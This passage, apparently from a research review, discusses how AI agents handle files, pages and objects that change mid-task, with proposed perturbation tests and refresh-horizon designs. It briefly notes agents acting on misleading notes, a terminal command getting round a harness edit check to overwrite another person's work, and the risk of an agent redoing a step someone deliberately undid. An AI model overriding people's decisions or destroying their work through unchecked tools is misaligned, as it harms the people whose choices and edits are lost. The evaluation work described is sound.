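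The three coding agents in *Ring-0 by Default* (2026) did better when someone else edited a file they were working on. In all 99 valid runs, they kept the other person's edit, either by rereading the file or by appending to it. The difference in tasks may explain why this result differs from the failures in the question-answering experiment. An agent that has to change a file has a reason to reopen it, while one that has to answer a question may already have what looks like the answer in its context.

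Neither study measures how often an agent redoes its own finished step after someone undoes it. A direct test could have an agent correct a function and then write its documentation. In half the runs, the harness would revert the function while the agent was writing. In some of these runs, a later command would fail because the correction was missing. In the others, no remaining step of the task would reveal the problem, so the agent could succeed only by checking its earlier work before finishing.

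Runs without a revert matter as much as runs with one, because an agent that rewrites every function as a precaution would pass the runs with a revert without noticing that the correction was missing.

The tester also has to make clear that redoing the step is right. A colleague may have reverted the file because the edit broke something, and a traveller may have cancelled the hotel on purpose. Redoing the edit or the booking could override that person's decision. CoRe, which puts moved objects back where the robot expects them, raises the same problem.

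### When the agent's own notes are wrong

Many software agents keep written notes, and a note that a step is complete can remain after someone undoes the step. Inner Monologue had the same problem when its feedback covered only the latest action. The software in the last row of the table of 40 questions solves only part of this problem, because it corrects outdated file contents in the agent's context but not any summary or plan the agent has already based on them.

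An agent's notes can also mislead it when the harness restores everything else. *Rollback the World, Keep the Reflection* (2026) describes an agent in a simulated household that got stuck because it was already holding a hand towel. After several attempts, the harness restored a point when the agent's hand was empty but kept the agent's notes, which by then included misleading claims about the task. The agent immediately picked up the towel again. It later wrote that an action was known to fail, then carried it out.

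Telling software agents which source to trust may partly protect them from outdated instructions. In *Stale Instruction Files Override the Code in Coding Agents* (2026), two coding agents usually followed an old instruction file even when it conflicted with the existing code. With one added sentence giving existing code priority over documentation, they followed the code in nine out of ten choices across 40 projects. The files were out of date before the agents started, so the experiment doesn't show whether such a sentence would help when something changes mid-task.

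### How often should an agent look again?

A robot's execution horizon is the number of actions it executes per prediction. For a software agent, the closest equivalent is the number of commands it runs between readings of the same file or page.

In the experiment with 40 questions, rereading a file after an alert was strongly associated with success. GLM 5.2 answered correctly in 17 of the 18 cases where it reread a file and in 6 of the 22 where it didn't. The model chose whether to reread, so the two groups of cases may have differed in other ways.

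Compared with giving no warning, making the agents view the changes before answering increased the amount of text they processed by 60% to 83%, while automatically correcting the old text reduced it slightly. The prototype could make these corrections only because all the changes went through an editing tool that it monitored. It would have missed a change made some other way.

*When Harnesses Lose the Signal* (2026) comes closest to varying the horizon directly. It leaves the environment unchanged but gives the agent an old or empty observation, then refreshes it after a chosen number of actions. Runs with and without the refresh start from the same state, so comparing them shows which failures the refresh prevents and which successes it disrupts. A perturbation test could use the same design but change the file itself, then refresh the observation after perhaps one, three or ten actions.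 Comparing these runs with undisturbed runs that refresh equally often would separate the benefit of new information from the harm caused by the interruption.

Even an agent that looks before every action can act on old information, because a web page can change while the model decides where to click, as *Atomicity for Agents* (2026) points out. On a set of test questions about robot tasks, MotorMind's developers found that GPT-6 Astra took 8.7 seconds per answer and a smaller model took 0.28 seconds. If a page changes at random about once a minute, the chance that it changes during that wait is about 13% for the slower model and 0.5% for the faster one. *Benchmarking and Improving GUI Agents in High-Dynamic Environments* (2026) tests a related problem, in which something important appears and disappears between two screenshots.

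To capture such failures, MotorMind's simulator advances one step for every 0.05 seconds that the model spends thinking. Time also runs continuously in Gaia2.

The coding harness in *Building Effective AI Coding Agents for the Terminal* (2026) records when the agent last read each file and rejects an edit if the file has changed since then. Robots lack this protection, because a robot can't make its grasp conditional on the cup still being in the same place. But the check covers only edits made with the harness's edit tool. *Ring-0 by Default* found that one of its three coding agents had a similar check, and that a terminal command could still overwrite another person's changes. Testers therefore need to report which tools the agent could use, because a model that recovers with one harness may destroy someone's work with another.
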